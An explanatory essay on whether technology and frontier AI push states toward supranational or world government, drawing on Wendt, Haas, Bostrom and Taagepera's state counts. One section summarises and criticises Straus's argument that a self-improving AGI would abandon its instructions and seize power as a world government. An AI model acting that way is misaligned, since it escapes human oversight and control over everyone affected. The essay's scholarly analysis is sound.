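# Whether technology pushes states toward supranational governance of AI, and the case for national sovereignty

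## What does it mean for AI to be governed above the level of the state?

National governments make most of the rules for AI companies. A government decides what a company may build on its territory, what it must disclose and which foreign customers it may supply, and no foreign body can cancel those decisions unless the government has already agreed to allow it. Under supranational governance, a body above the state would make AI rules that bind member countries even when some of them object. The European Union already does this for its twenty-seven members through its AI Act, but no comparable body exists for the whole world.

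People argued about authority above the state long before AI. Dante proposed a universal monarch in the early fourteenth century, and Albert Einstein called in 1946 for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts. Cold War rivalry made such plans look hopeless, but *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) described the idea as returning to mainstream scholarship on international relations.

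Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has revived the question of governance above the state. Governments are racing to secure it before their rivals do, private companies build most of the leading systems, and a model's effects can cross borders as easily as any other software. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, liken frontier AI more to electricity than to any single weapon. Its many uses make it harder to govern with a treaty that bans one device.

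### Five steps, from coordination to a singleton

People who support "global governance of AI" can mean very different things by it. They may disagree about who makes decisions, whether a decision binds a state that objects, who enforces it, and whether a state can leave.

| Step | Who decides? | Does it bind a state that objects? | Who enforces? | Can a state leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal coordination | Each government, for itself | No | No one | There is nothing to leave |
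| Intergovernmental agreement | The governments that sign | Only if it has consented to the treaty | Each government at home; the others can complain or retaliate | Usually, after giving notice |
| Supranational authority | A common body, often by majority vote | Yes, within the powers that members gave it | Common courts, working through national officials | Often, at a cost |
| World state | A global authority | Yes | The authority, which alone may license organised force | Not lawfully, unless the authority agrees |
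| Singleton | Whatever agency is at the top | Yes in practice, whether or not the agency has any right to rule | The agency itself | No |

Suppose a rule forbids anyone to train an AI model above a certain size until inspectors have found the plans safe. Under informal coordination, officials from several countries would compare test results and perhaps agree on a common threshold, and each government would then decide for itself what to do. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 began as this kind of coordination. Most of the world's states endorsed it, but it had no legal force and no means of enforcement, so it left their sovereignty intact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* points out.

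A treaty would make the threshold legally binding, but only on governments that ratified it. The two human rights covenants of the mid-1960s bind most states in this way, and governments took care that the covenants did not limit their constitutional authority. A country that stayed out of an AI treaty could train any system it liked, and might attract companies from countries that had joined.

Under a supranational authority, a government consents once, when it joins, and is then bound by decisions it may have voted against. The European Union is the standard example. Its court's rulings bind members, and on many subjects a large enough majority of governments can pass a law over the objections of the rest. Members can also leave, as the United Kingdom did after its 2016 referendum. An AI authority on this model could refuse to permit a training run in a member country even if that country's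 government wanted it to go ahead.

A world state would go further. Alexander Wendt's *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) defines it as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and lists three changes that would have to happen first. States would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and hand decisions about the use of their combined force to a common authority. They would cease to be sovereign at the third step. The authority could then lawfully send troops against a government that sheltered a forbidden AI project, roughly as a state can against a defiant province today. Countries could otherwise keep their own armies, economies and local politics, and a completed European Union extended to the whole globe would qualify as a world state.

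The last step, a singleton, differs in kind from the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), or even a moral code that everyone follows because those who follow it favour one another. A singleton therefore doesn't need a treaty, legitimacy or a government in the usual sense. If one company's AI gave it such a lead that no state could resist its wishes, the company would be a singleton, and the inspectors in the example would either work for the company or stop working. A world government too weak to put down a revolt would not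 be a singleton.

Actual proposals do not always fit on one step. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed an irrevocable league of European princes, with a permanent congress to settle their disputes. The members were to make war together on any prince who defied the congress. Like a world state, the league would have bound dissenting members and barred them from leaving, but all the soldiers would have stayed under national control. The European Union also binds dissenting members, but it lets them leave. For AI, the rules on leaving may matter more than the voting rule, since a state that can leave on short notice can do so just when a limit on training begins to hurt it.

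Supranational authority can also vary in scope. A body could have final authority over the training of large models and nothing else, while Wendt's world state, which is concerned only with organised violence, might leave AI to national governments except when it is used as a weapon.

### Legal and practical sovereignty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means a right to command, not just the power to make people obey. In this legal sense, a state is sovereign if no outside body is entitled to overrule it. A state can be sovereign on some matters and not on others. Members of the European Union, for example, keep the final say on defence but have given up much of it on trade. People also use the word in a practical sense, to mean a state's ability to control what happens on its territory and across its borders.

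A state can lose either kind of sovereignty and keep the other. The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, calls sovereignty a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its own borders, yet no outside power had taken over the authority to govern it. The countries of eastern Europe during the Cold War had full recognition as independent states while the Soviet Union shaped their institutions from within. Members of the European Union used their legal freedom to sign treaties to create courts and a monetary authority that stand above them. Krasner argues more broadly that there was never a golden age in which states had all of these goods. An argument that AI is "eroding" sovereignty therefore needs to specify which part is being lost and which period is the comparison.

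Much of the current discussion of sovereignty over AI concerns practical sovereignty. Srivastava and Bullock quote a French government commission that warned in 2024 that the country's lag in AI "undermines our sovereignty". The worry was that France depended on technology it did not control, much of it held by foreign companies. No foreign body had acquired a right to overrule the French government.

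Joining a larger body might even increase a state's practical control. Scholars speak of "sovereignty costs" when a state accepts another's authority, but Srivastava and Bullock observe that European Union membership may also give a country capacities it could never have had alone, which they call a "sovereignty boon". By the same logic, a small country with no influence over models built in California might gain practical control by giving up some legal authority to a global regulator. That would depend on how often the regulator's other members outvoted it.

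### Why states may fail to agree on their own

International relations theory has a standard explanation for why states that face a common danger do not simply agree to remove it. The explanation starts from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of an authority above states, not disorder. States under anarchy trade, exchange ambassadors and keep a great many treaties. Even Thomas Hobbes, who thought life without a government was miserable for individuals, believed that states could bear the condition better because they protect their subjects' livelihoods. But under anarchy, no one can guarantee that states will keep their agreements.

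One consequence is the security dilemma, which John Herz named in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side without a common authority fear attack, so they acquire power to protect themselves from one another. This makes the others feel less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates it with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this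 position half correct, because Germany did aim its navy at Britain, but the British overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the British fleet.

AI could produce the same pattern. A government that trains a model to find flaws in its own computer networks can also use it on everyone else's, and its rivals cannot easily tell which use it intends.

The security dilemma often comes with a collective action problem, a situation in which all parties would gain if all cooperated but each has some reason not to. Jervis describes two versions. In the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau, hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit the others get nothing. Every hunter likes the shared stag best and deserts only for fear that someone else will. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would most like to cheat while the other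 cooperates. If C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, with a player's own move written first, the preferences run:

- Stag Hunt: CC, then DC, then DD, then CD
- Prisoner's Dilemma: DC, then CC, then DD, then CD

Only the first two places differ, but the difference is large. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

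Officials sometimes reason this way. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if Russia alone did, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum therefore favoured building, and did not mention the possibility that neither side might build.

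How much authority above the state governments would need depends partly on which of two games they are playing over AI. If they all want safe AI most of all and race only because they distrust one another, a treaty that provides reliable verification (ways to check that the others are keeping an agreement) might be enough. If each would rather win the race while the others hold back, verification alone would not be enough, and something would also have to leave cheaters worse off. That need not be a higher authority, because players who expect to meet repeatedly can have enough reason to cooperate. But Jervis also notes that in a Prisoner's Dilemma each player would give up the power to defect if the others lost it too, and a supranational authority is one way to arrange that.

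### Three separate claims

Three separate questions about supranational governance of AI are easily confused: whether it will come, whether the world needs it to avoid disaster, and whether it would be desirable on the whole. Rousseau kept these questions apart when he commented on Saint-Pierre's proposed league. He thought the plan perfectly rational but doubted that the princes would ever adopt it voluntarily. Since only a revolution could then establish the league, he wondered whether there was more reason to want it or to fear it.

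An agency with the power to shut down any data centre in the world could be likely, necessary or desirable without being either of the other two. After a frightening but minor accident, for example, the two leading powers might impose it on everyone else, mainly to protect their own lead, even though ordinary national regulation would have dealt with the danger and few people would benefit. In another case, the agency might be necessary because someone would otherwise build a catastrophic system sooner or later. But the great powers might never agree to it, and it might work only through surveillance so complete and permanent that people could reasonably prefer to take their chances. Or it might be merely desirable, saving countries the expense of duplicate inspections and giving small ones a voice, while the world could get by without it and the leading powers would refuse to join.

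The claims can still influence one another. In 2003 Wendt argued only that a world state was coming, whether people liked it or not. In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt 2015), he still considered it inevitable but now thought the moral case was part of the explanation. He argued that even a world of peaceful democracies would be unstable, because each state would keep the right to kill foreigners who have no say in the matter, which conflicts with the democratic principle that power should answer to those it affects. Moral judgement can also work in the opposite direction. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, but allows that "enlightened resistance" may make one less likely to form if its costs and risks outweigh its benefits.

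## Why might technology push political authority upward?

A forecast of authority above the state needs a cause, since governments seldom invite anyone to overrule them. Theorists have proposed four ways in which technology could supply one. Put as premises, they run:

1. Weapons become so destructive, and reach so far, that a state can no longer protect the people on its territory, and only a larger authority could.
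2. Technology creates practical problems that cross borders. States set up joint agencies to deal with them, and the agencies' powers spread to new fields.
3. States compete, and those that are larger, better organised or quicker to use new technology absorb the others or force them to adapt.
4. Some inventions would ruin civilisation unless a global authority governed their use.

Each premise has some history or reasoning behind it, but none leads to a world authority without further assumptions.

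### Weapons that outreach the state

In 1957, John Herz argued that people had come to live in territorial states for protection. In the Middle Ages, a castle or walled town could keep its people safe, and they obeyed whoever held it. Artillery brought down the walls, and protection became the work of kings who could defend a whole frontier. Herz described the territorial state as having a "hard shell". Blockades, propaganda and bombers had weakened the shell, and he thought nuclear weapons had destroyed it. He softened this view in 1968, when states showed no sign of disappearing.

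The political scientist Daniel Deudney turned Herz's observation into a more general theory. His term "violence interdependence" refers to how much violent harm people can do to one another, given their weapons and the distances between them. As it rises, so does the size of the area that needs a common government. Wendt summarises the argument by comparing states before the nuclear age to billiard balls and states today to eggs. Hobbes exempted states from his own argument for government partly because they are harder to destroy than individuals, and nuclear missiles remove much of that difference. AI might have a similar effect if attackers could use it to shut down power stations on another continent. Deudney claims only that integration is probable, and he also wants constitutional limits on any larger authority.

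Deudney treats new weapons as coming from outside politics. Wendt traces them to the security dilemma, in which rivals copy whatever weapon works and so raise the minimum each state needs for safety. As a result, anarchy among states keeps producing technology that makes the lack of a common government harder to bear.

Even so, Wendt doubts that this process could produce a world state by itself, for two reasons drawn from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. The first is deterrence. A person in Hobbes's state of nature might kill a neighbour and remain safe, but a government that attacks a nuclear power must expect a fatal counterattack. As long as leaders are not suicidal, they may prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty. The second is that Hobbes explained why people should obey a government that already exists. Before it exists, whoever disarms first is defenceless against everyone else,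 and even the new government's soldiers would have no higher power protecting them from one another.

The record since 1945 fits Kavka's view better than Herz's first forecast. The leading nuclear powers have been able to destroy one another for more than half a century, but none has placed its arsenal under a common authority.

### Wendt's second driver

Wendt therefore adds a second driver, the desire for recognition, which he takes from Hegel. He means legal standing as someone whose rights others must respect, rather than admiration or esteem, which no state could enforce. A master might like to receive recognition without returning it, but Hegel thought that recognition means little to the master if it comes from a slave he considers worthless, and that the slave will resist when a chance comes. Wendt concludes that unequal orders can last a long time but are unstable in the end.

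Wendt argues that national borders create an unequal order of this kind, because a state protects its citizens but keeps the right to kill foreigners. The desire for recognition gives people a reason to object to each arrangement, and increasingly destructive wars make each one more dangerous to keep. He divides the process into five stages.

| Stage | What states owe one another | Why the arrangement does not last |
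|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; each treats the others as enemies | Equals exhaust themselves preparing for war, and conquered peoples revolt |
| Society of states | Respect for sovereignty, though limited wars remain acceptable | War becomes costlier, and people object to dying when nobody threatens their state's existence |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | Nobody has a duty to help the victim if one state turns aggressive |
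| Collective security | Defence of any member under attack | Members can still leave, rearm and stop recognising others |
| World state | Obedience to a common authority over organised force | It lasts, apart from temporary disruptions |

Wendt's sequence allows for setbacks. He argues that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the 1940s, the conquered peoples would eventually have broken away and restarted the process, unless the Axis had recognised them as full subjects and so created a world state by another route.

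Wendt calls the move from collective security to a world state the most difficult step in the argument. By then states already have peace and mutual defence, so it is not obvious what more they would want. He answers that recognition a state can withdraw is a matter of goodwill and does not give other states a right to it. Governments that saw themselves as law-abiding would struggle to justify keeping the option to withdraw recognition, especially if they remembered the earlier wars.

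The great powers would have the least to gain from a world state, since they can already treat others much as they like. Wendt expects the spread of weapons to change their minds. Small states and groups such as al-Qaeda would become able to threaten the great powers, and middling states would merge to balance them. But the great powers could respond without forming a world state, for example by trying to keep the weapons out of other hands. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear arsenals and forbids them to its other members.

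Vaughn Shannon objected to the idea of inevitability itself. Wendt was a leading constructivist, one of the scholars who hold that shared ideas and practices shape international politics, and had written that "anarchy is what states make of it". Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, accused him of abandoning that position. Shannon wrote that very little, except perhaps death, is beyond the reach of free will and social construction. If people made the state system, they could presumably also choose to keep it.

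Wendt published a reply the same year, though he had already anticipated the charge in his 2003 article. There he compares the state system to a kitten, which does not try to become a cat but will become one unless disease or death intervenes. He argues that people choose the route and the pace, and can block progress toward a world state for a time, but that the same pressures return because any other arrangement leaves someone without secure recognition. He adds that people who gave up the freedom to make war would gain an ability to act together that they could never have under anarchy.

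The kitten analogy gives Wendt only limited support, because people know what kittens become from watching many of them grow up, whereas there is only one world system and nobody has seen it mature. Wendt acknowledges this difficulty and suggests looking for evidence in the long-run merging of political units, the histories of individual states and computer simulations. Such evidence could make a world state seem more or less likely, but it could hardly show that no other arrangement would last.

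The theory also has no deadline. In 2003 Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within a century, and in a later talk he said "100 or 200 years". He even counts the creation of new states after decolonisation as support, because he thinks peoples need recognition before they will agree to share authority. He may be right, but a theory is hard to test if both mergers and break-ups count as evidence for it. Shannon's objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that a world state is "inevitable", though it leaves open whether the pressures toward one exist.

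### Agencies that grow

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, proposed a gentler route, which scholars call functionalism, in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He thought that governments would not agree on a world constitution but might let a joint agency run a particular service, such as shipping or aviation, over as wide an area as the service needed. Each agency would take over a small part of the governments' authority, and borders would matter less as people came to rely on the agencies.

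The American political scientist Ernst Haas examined a related idea in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community. Six countries had founded the Community a few years earlier and given it a High Authority whose decisions could bind them. Haas doubted that technical work would stay separate from politics, so he looked at the companies, trade unions and officials who stood to gain from joint rules. A common market in coal, for instance, worked poorly while railways charged more to carry foreign coal than domestic coal, which gave supporters of the market a reason to want common transport rules too. Haas called this process spillover, and he expected people to direct more of their demands, and some of their loyalty, to the Community.

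An AI agency could grow in the same way. Suppose several governments opened a joint office to test models before release. Its staff might soon find that they could not tell whether a company had submitted its most capable model unless they knew how much computing power the company had used. They would ask for records of its chips, and later for the right to inspect its data centres. The governments might end up with an international inspectorate that they would never have voted for.

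European history also contains good evidence of where spillover stops. The same six governments signed a treaty in 1952 to create a common army, and the French parliament rejected it two years later. In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French ministers from the Community's main meetings for about six months, partly to resist the spread of majority voting. Haas later conceded that he had underrated nationalism. Wendt treats European integration as evidence for his own theory, but he grants that members have given up the least control over defence and national security.

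Frontier AI raises both ordinary regulatory issues and security issues. Testing a medical chatbot is much like regulating coal, but an inspector who can examine a company's best model may also learn what it can do for an army or an intelligence service. Governments might accept a testing office but stop it from growing once it began to affect their security.

### Competition and its missing last step

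The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) that political units do not give up their independence voluntarily. He looked at cases from tiny villages to great empires and reported no genuine exception. By his account, villages were independent until perhaps 5000 BC and then began to combine at an ever faster pace.

In Carneiro's account, war combined villages into larger political units only where the losers could not leave. In the Amazon basin, where land was plentiful, they could move away and farm somewhere else. In the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, they were confined by desert, mountains and sea, so they stayed, paid tribute and lost their independence. Successful villages grew into chiefdoms, and wars between chiefdoms produced states. In *The Circumscription Theory* (2012), four decades after proposing this account, Carneiro was still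 contrasting it with theories in which villages unite peacefully for mutual benefit. The European Union looks like an exception to his rule that political units combine through war, although its founders acted soon after two world wars and with Soviet troops in the middle of Germany.

Later research casts doubt on Carneiro's starting assumption that every community would conquer its neighbours if it could. *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, a statistical comparison across cultures, found that wars of conquest were strongly associated with political centralisation and almost absent among independent communities. Conquest may therefore better explain how existing chiefdoms and states expanded than how the earliest ones arose.

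Competition can change states without destroying any of them. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered this as a foundation for technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. He called his account "military–economic adaptationism". People have real choices about which tools to build and how to live with them, and these choices are easy to see in the history of one town or one decade. Over longer periods and larger areas, however, military and economic competition narrows the range of choices that can survive. Japan, for example, restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries and could safely fall behind in weaponry. This became dangerous when American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army and railways.

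Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders do more to speed the adoption of new technology when competition between states is stronger, because they fear that a backward country will be open to attack or coercion. The same fear could lead a government to adopt AI faster than it thinks wise. But a state can keep up with its rivals without merging with them, as Japan did when it copied Western industry.

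Competition also does not explain why the last few large states would unite under a single world authority, though it can explain why thousands of small units became a few large ones. Competition favours larger units because they can better hold off rivals. A world authority would have no rivals, so no competitor would punish it for being badly organised, and no outside enemy would give its members a reason to stay together. One state might conquer the rest if a new technology let it do so without ruinous retaliation, but the theory gives no reason why this must happen.

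Nuclear deterrence can explain why states might never consolidate into a world state, because two states that can each destroy the other have no safe way to defeat each other. In a 2015 talk, Wendt said that anyone who denies that a world state is coming has to explain why consolidation would stop, and he found a permanent balance between two states implausible. But he had accepted the point about deterrence in 2003, which is why his theory depends so heavily on recognition.

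### Inventions that may need a global authority

The remaining mechanism starts from what the world might need. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

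Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, so that many act from self-interest and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade.

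He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1, "easy nukes": mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.
- Type 2a, "safe first strike": powerful actors, usually states, gain both the ability to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use it. During the Cold War, missile submarines made it hard for either side to destroy the other's weapons in one blow. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had more reason to strike first.
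- Type 2b, "worse global warming": a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the total is ruinous.
- Type 0, "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden danger, and its users destroy civilisation by accident. The name comes from the remote possibility that a physics experiment could convert the Earth into a strange form of matter.

The case for a global authority is strongest for Types 2a and 2b, because a national government may have an incentive to cause the harm or to leave others to prevent it. For Type 1, the main remedy would be policing inside each country, with surveillance far beyond anything that exists now. A global authority would still matter because one government's refusal to police this way could endanger everybody. A global authority would help least with Type 0, because people unaware of the danger would go ahead even if they were perfectly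 coordinated.

A race can turn the risk of an accident into a Type 2a vulnerability. Before the first atomic test, Manhattan Project scientists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had found a 1 per cent chance that it would, and had needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might produce a Type 2a vulnerability.

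Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He thinks that stopping all technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing down the most dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones could help, but not for long if protective technologies remained much harder to develop than destructive ones. The argument for global governance therefore depends partly on ruling out the alternatives, and it is weaker the more these partial measures can do.

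Even if the hypothesis is true, the world may not get the governance it needs. Bostrom's own example of the Cold War is the best evidence for this. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger. They could have greatly reduced it, and saved more than ten trillion dollars, by scrapping most of their weapons, but decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A more dangerous technology might make states more willing to cooperate, but it might also give them a stronger incentive to cheat or too little time to negotiate. A global authority could also arise without agreement if one superpower became strong enough to impose the necessary rules on everyone else.

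Bostrom predicted in his earlier singleton hypothesis that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He bases this partly on the long movement from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. He also thinks that better surveillance or a decisive lead in AI could help a singleton to form, while cryptography might make some kinds harder to establish. A need for global governance would make a singleton more likely only if people recognised that need and acted on it. A catastrophe might persuade them to act, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But the founders of the United Nations gave five of the victors of the Second World War a veto in the Security Council, so the strongest states could still block any action against themselves.

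### An AI that creates the authority itself

In *AI will create a World Government*, Ira Straus (2025) tries to bypass the reluctance of states altogether. He thinks humanity needs a world government to survive its own technology, but concedes that more than a century of organised campaigning has brought no movement towards a free, federal one. He argues that competition between nations makes it impossible even to slow dangerous inventions, and that international organisations have been growing weaker. He expects all the familiar methods to keep failing in the near future.

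Straus looks instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do all the intellectual work people do. He predicts that an AGI would improve itself so quickly that it could set up its own world government, and that it would probably do so to make the world stable and secure its own position. He calls this a "Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate last attempt, and concedes that it could produce either a total tyranny or an unusually free society. He doubts that an AGI would keep its programmed instructions once it began to rewrite itself, so he hopes that people could persuade it to leave them some autonomy.

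This would be a singleton, unlike supranational authority of the European kind, because no state would have consented to it. Straus's argument doesn't depend on persuading governments to give up sovereignty, but it does need several large assumptions. The first AGI would have to get so far ahead that nobody could match it, and then stop any others from appearing. It would also have to want to govern. Straus gives reasons for each assumption, but mostly asserts that they are likely.

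Straus treats the arrival of AGI as certain because he holds that anything possible becomes inevitable given enough time. That does not follow, since one possible event can permanently prevent another, and Straus himself makes an exception for humanity dying out first. Even if someone does build an AGI, it might not seek power over governments, or governments might be able to stop it.

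## Does the long record of history show political units merging into one?

Over five thousand years, independent political units have become far fewer and much larger. Wendt hoped this trend would support his forecast of a world state, and several scholars have tried to measure it. But the number of states has risen steeply since the Second World War, and forecasts of when only one will remain range from about the year 2200 to the year 5000.

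### Counting the units

In a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units around 1500 BC, most of them single villages, and 193 in 2005. Villages kept growing and splitting throughout this period, but larger units absorbed them faster than new ones formed. Carneiro called the trend toward fewer units almost irresistible.

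The early figures are educated guesses. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, the political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997) cites an earlier version of Carneiro's count, from 1978. It estimated that the number of political units rose from below 200,000 around 9000 BC to a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC, and projected that it would fall to one by about 2300. Because the number rose for some eight thousand years before it began to fall, someone extrapolating from the same figures in 1000 BC would have predicted further growth.

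A simple count also gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. Taagepera used an "effective number" instead, a measure that political scientists had developed for comparing party systems:

N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

Here A is the world's total land area outside Antarctica, and Aᵢ is the area of each state. If four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land, N is 3.0, because the smallest state barely affects it. This makes N useful for ancient history, where small states often left no record. Taagepera took his areas mostly from the coloured patches in historical atlases, and repeated the calculation with populations.

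Measured by area, the effective number of political units fell from perhaps a million before the first Egyptian and Mesopotamian states to 24 in 1995, when the actual number was about 200. It was lowest in 1925, at 9, when the British Empire was at its largest. Much of the fall came in bursts. The number was at least 8,000 until 650 BC but has stayed at or below 1,300 since 500 BC, even when empires collapsed. Taagepera attributes this drop to better ways of governing at a distance, such as the relay stations that sped up messages across the Persian Empire. He sees a less certain third drop after 1600, which he links to the compass and later the telegraph.

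The population figures support the idea of steady merging much less. The effective number by population reached about 5 around AD 100 and has shown no clear downward trend since. It was about 5 again after 1800 and had risen to 15 by 1995. Much of the later concentration by area came from states claiming land where few people lived, such as Siberia, the Canadian tundra and the Australian desert. As Taagepera points out, no such land is left outside Antarctica, so a state can now set a new record for area only by taking territory from another state or joining with it.

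### What made societies larger

If technology drove the growth of states, societies should have grown after they acquired particular tools. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, tested this with Seshat, a databank on past societies. Some theories hold that societies grew because larger governments could provide useful public goods, while others emphasise class struggle or war. The researchers turned these theories into 17 measurable factors and compared more than 100,000 combinations to see which best accounted for the growth in societies' scale and complexity.

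According to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, the best-supported combination of factors was more productive agriculture and new military technologies, the most important being iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. This fits the jump that Taagepera dates to between 650 and 500 BC. He also thinks light cavalry had a crucial effect on the size of Middle Eastern states around that time, and notes that it reached China some four centuries later, when the state of Qin used it to conquer its rivals.

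*Rise of the war machines*, another study based on Seshat, covers almost 10,000 years and finds that military technology advanced with world population, with connections between regions, and with enabling inventions such as ironworking and horse riding. The population, territory and administrative sophistication of individual states played no major role. This is some evidence against the possibility that large states were better at inventing weapons, which would make the weapons a result of growth and not a cause.

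These results make it more credible that technology enlarged states before the Industrial Revolution, but they are less independent of one another than they may seem. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which drew on Seshat. Greater complexity also does not show that societies merged, since a society can add officials and ranks without absorbing a neighbour. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies often shrank when they failed to develop institutions for controlling larger areas, though increases in complexity were more common than decreases.

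The finding about weapons is harder to apply to the present. Cavalry helped some states conquer others, whereas nuclear weapons deter conquest. A new military technology may therefore push towards larger states or protect existing ones, depending on whether it favours conquest or retaliation. The Seshat result can't show which effect AI would have.

### Why the forecasts differ by centuries

To project his figures forward, Taagepera assumed that the effective number of states falls by a constant percentage each year. The curve that best fits the areas is

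N = 1300e^(−0.0019t)

where t is the year AD. On this curve the number halves about every 365 years and reaches one around 3800. The population curve reaches one around 4300. Since a single state would hold all the land and all the people at the same moment, the two dates ought to agree, and Taagepera found that slightly different curves would meet at one in 3982.

Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data: An Exercise in Archaeomancy*, scored 289 archaeological cases for political integration and fitted a quadratic curve to the trend over the past 12,000 years. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, revised Taagepera's earlier dates. Taagepera's 1997 article also reports two older forecasts, by Raoul Naroll and Louis Marano.

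| Forecast | What it projects | Date of a single state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Growth of the largest empires | Even chance by 2200 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of independent units | About 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number of states | 3800 by area, 4300 by population |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Level of political integration | By 5000 |
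| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number of states | 3700 by area, 5000 by population |

The disagreement over dates comes more from the assumed shape of the curve than from the data. If the number of units fell at a constant percentage rate from Carneiro's 600,000 in 1000 BC to his 193 in 2005, and kept falling at that rate, it would reach one around AD 4000, close to Taagepera's date. To reach one by 2300, Carneiro's date, the number would have to halve about every 39 years from 2005 onward, much faster than that constant rate. Carneiro was more cautious in an interview published with the 2005 lecture, where he said that a world state, if it came at all, would take hundreds of years and maybe thousands.

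Even when researchers agree on the shape of the trend, small differences in its slope matter because the projection covers such a long period. Lowering Taagepera's annual rate of decline from 0.19 to 0.18 per cent delays the single state by about two centuries. Actual values have also differed from his trend line by as much as a factor of ten. The lower edge of that range reaches a single state around 2600, so he considers even a short-lived world state highly unlikely before then.

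Forecasters can also mistake a feature of their own time for a permanent one. In 1967, Naroll assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, and he saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union to break up, as it did in 1991.

### More states since 1945

The number of countries has grown over the past century. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2017) count 125 countries in 1820, only 54 a century later, and 76 by 1949. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945, 99 by the end of 1960, 127 in 1970, 159 in 1990 and 189 in 2000. South Sudan became the 193rd member in 2011. Membership figures exaggerate the early growth a little, because countries such as Italy and Japan already existed when they joined in the 1950s. But most of the increase was real, and many of the new states were small. More than half of the 191 members in 2005 had fewer people than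 Massachusetts, according to The Tufts Daily's *Economics of the size of nations* (2005).

Decolonisation produced most of the new states up to the 1970s, as European empires gave up territories in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. In the early 1990s the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke apart and Czechoslovakia split in two.

The number of countries fell during the nineteenth century as trade grew, and rose between the world wars as trade collapsed. After 1950, however, trade and the number of countries rose together. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) offers an explanation. A large country gives its firms a large home market, but this matters less when firms in a small country can sell to the whole world.

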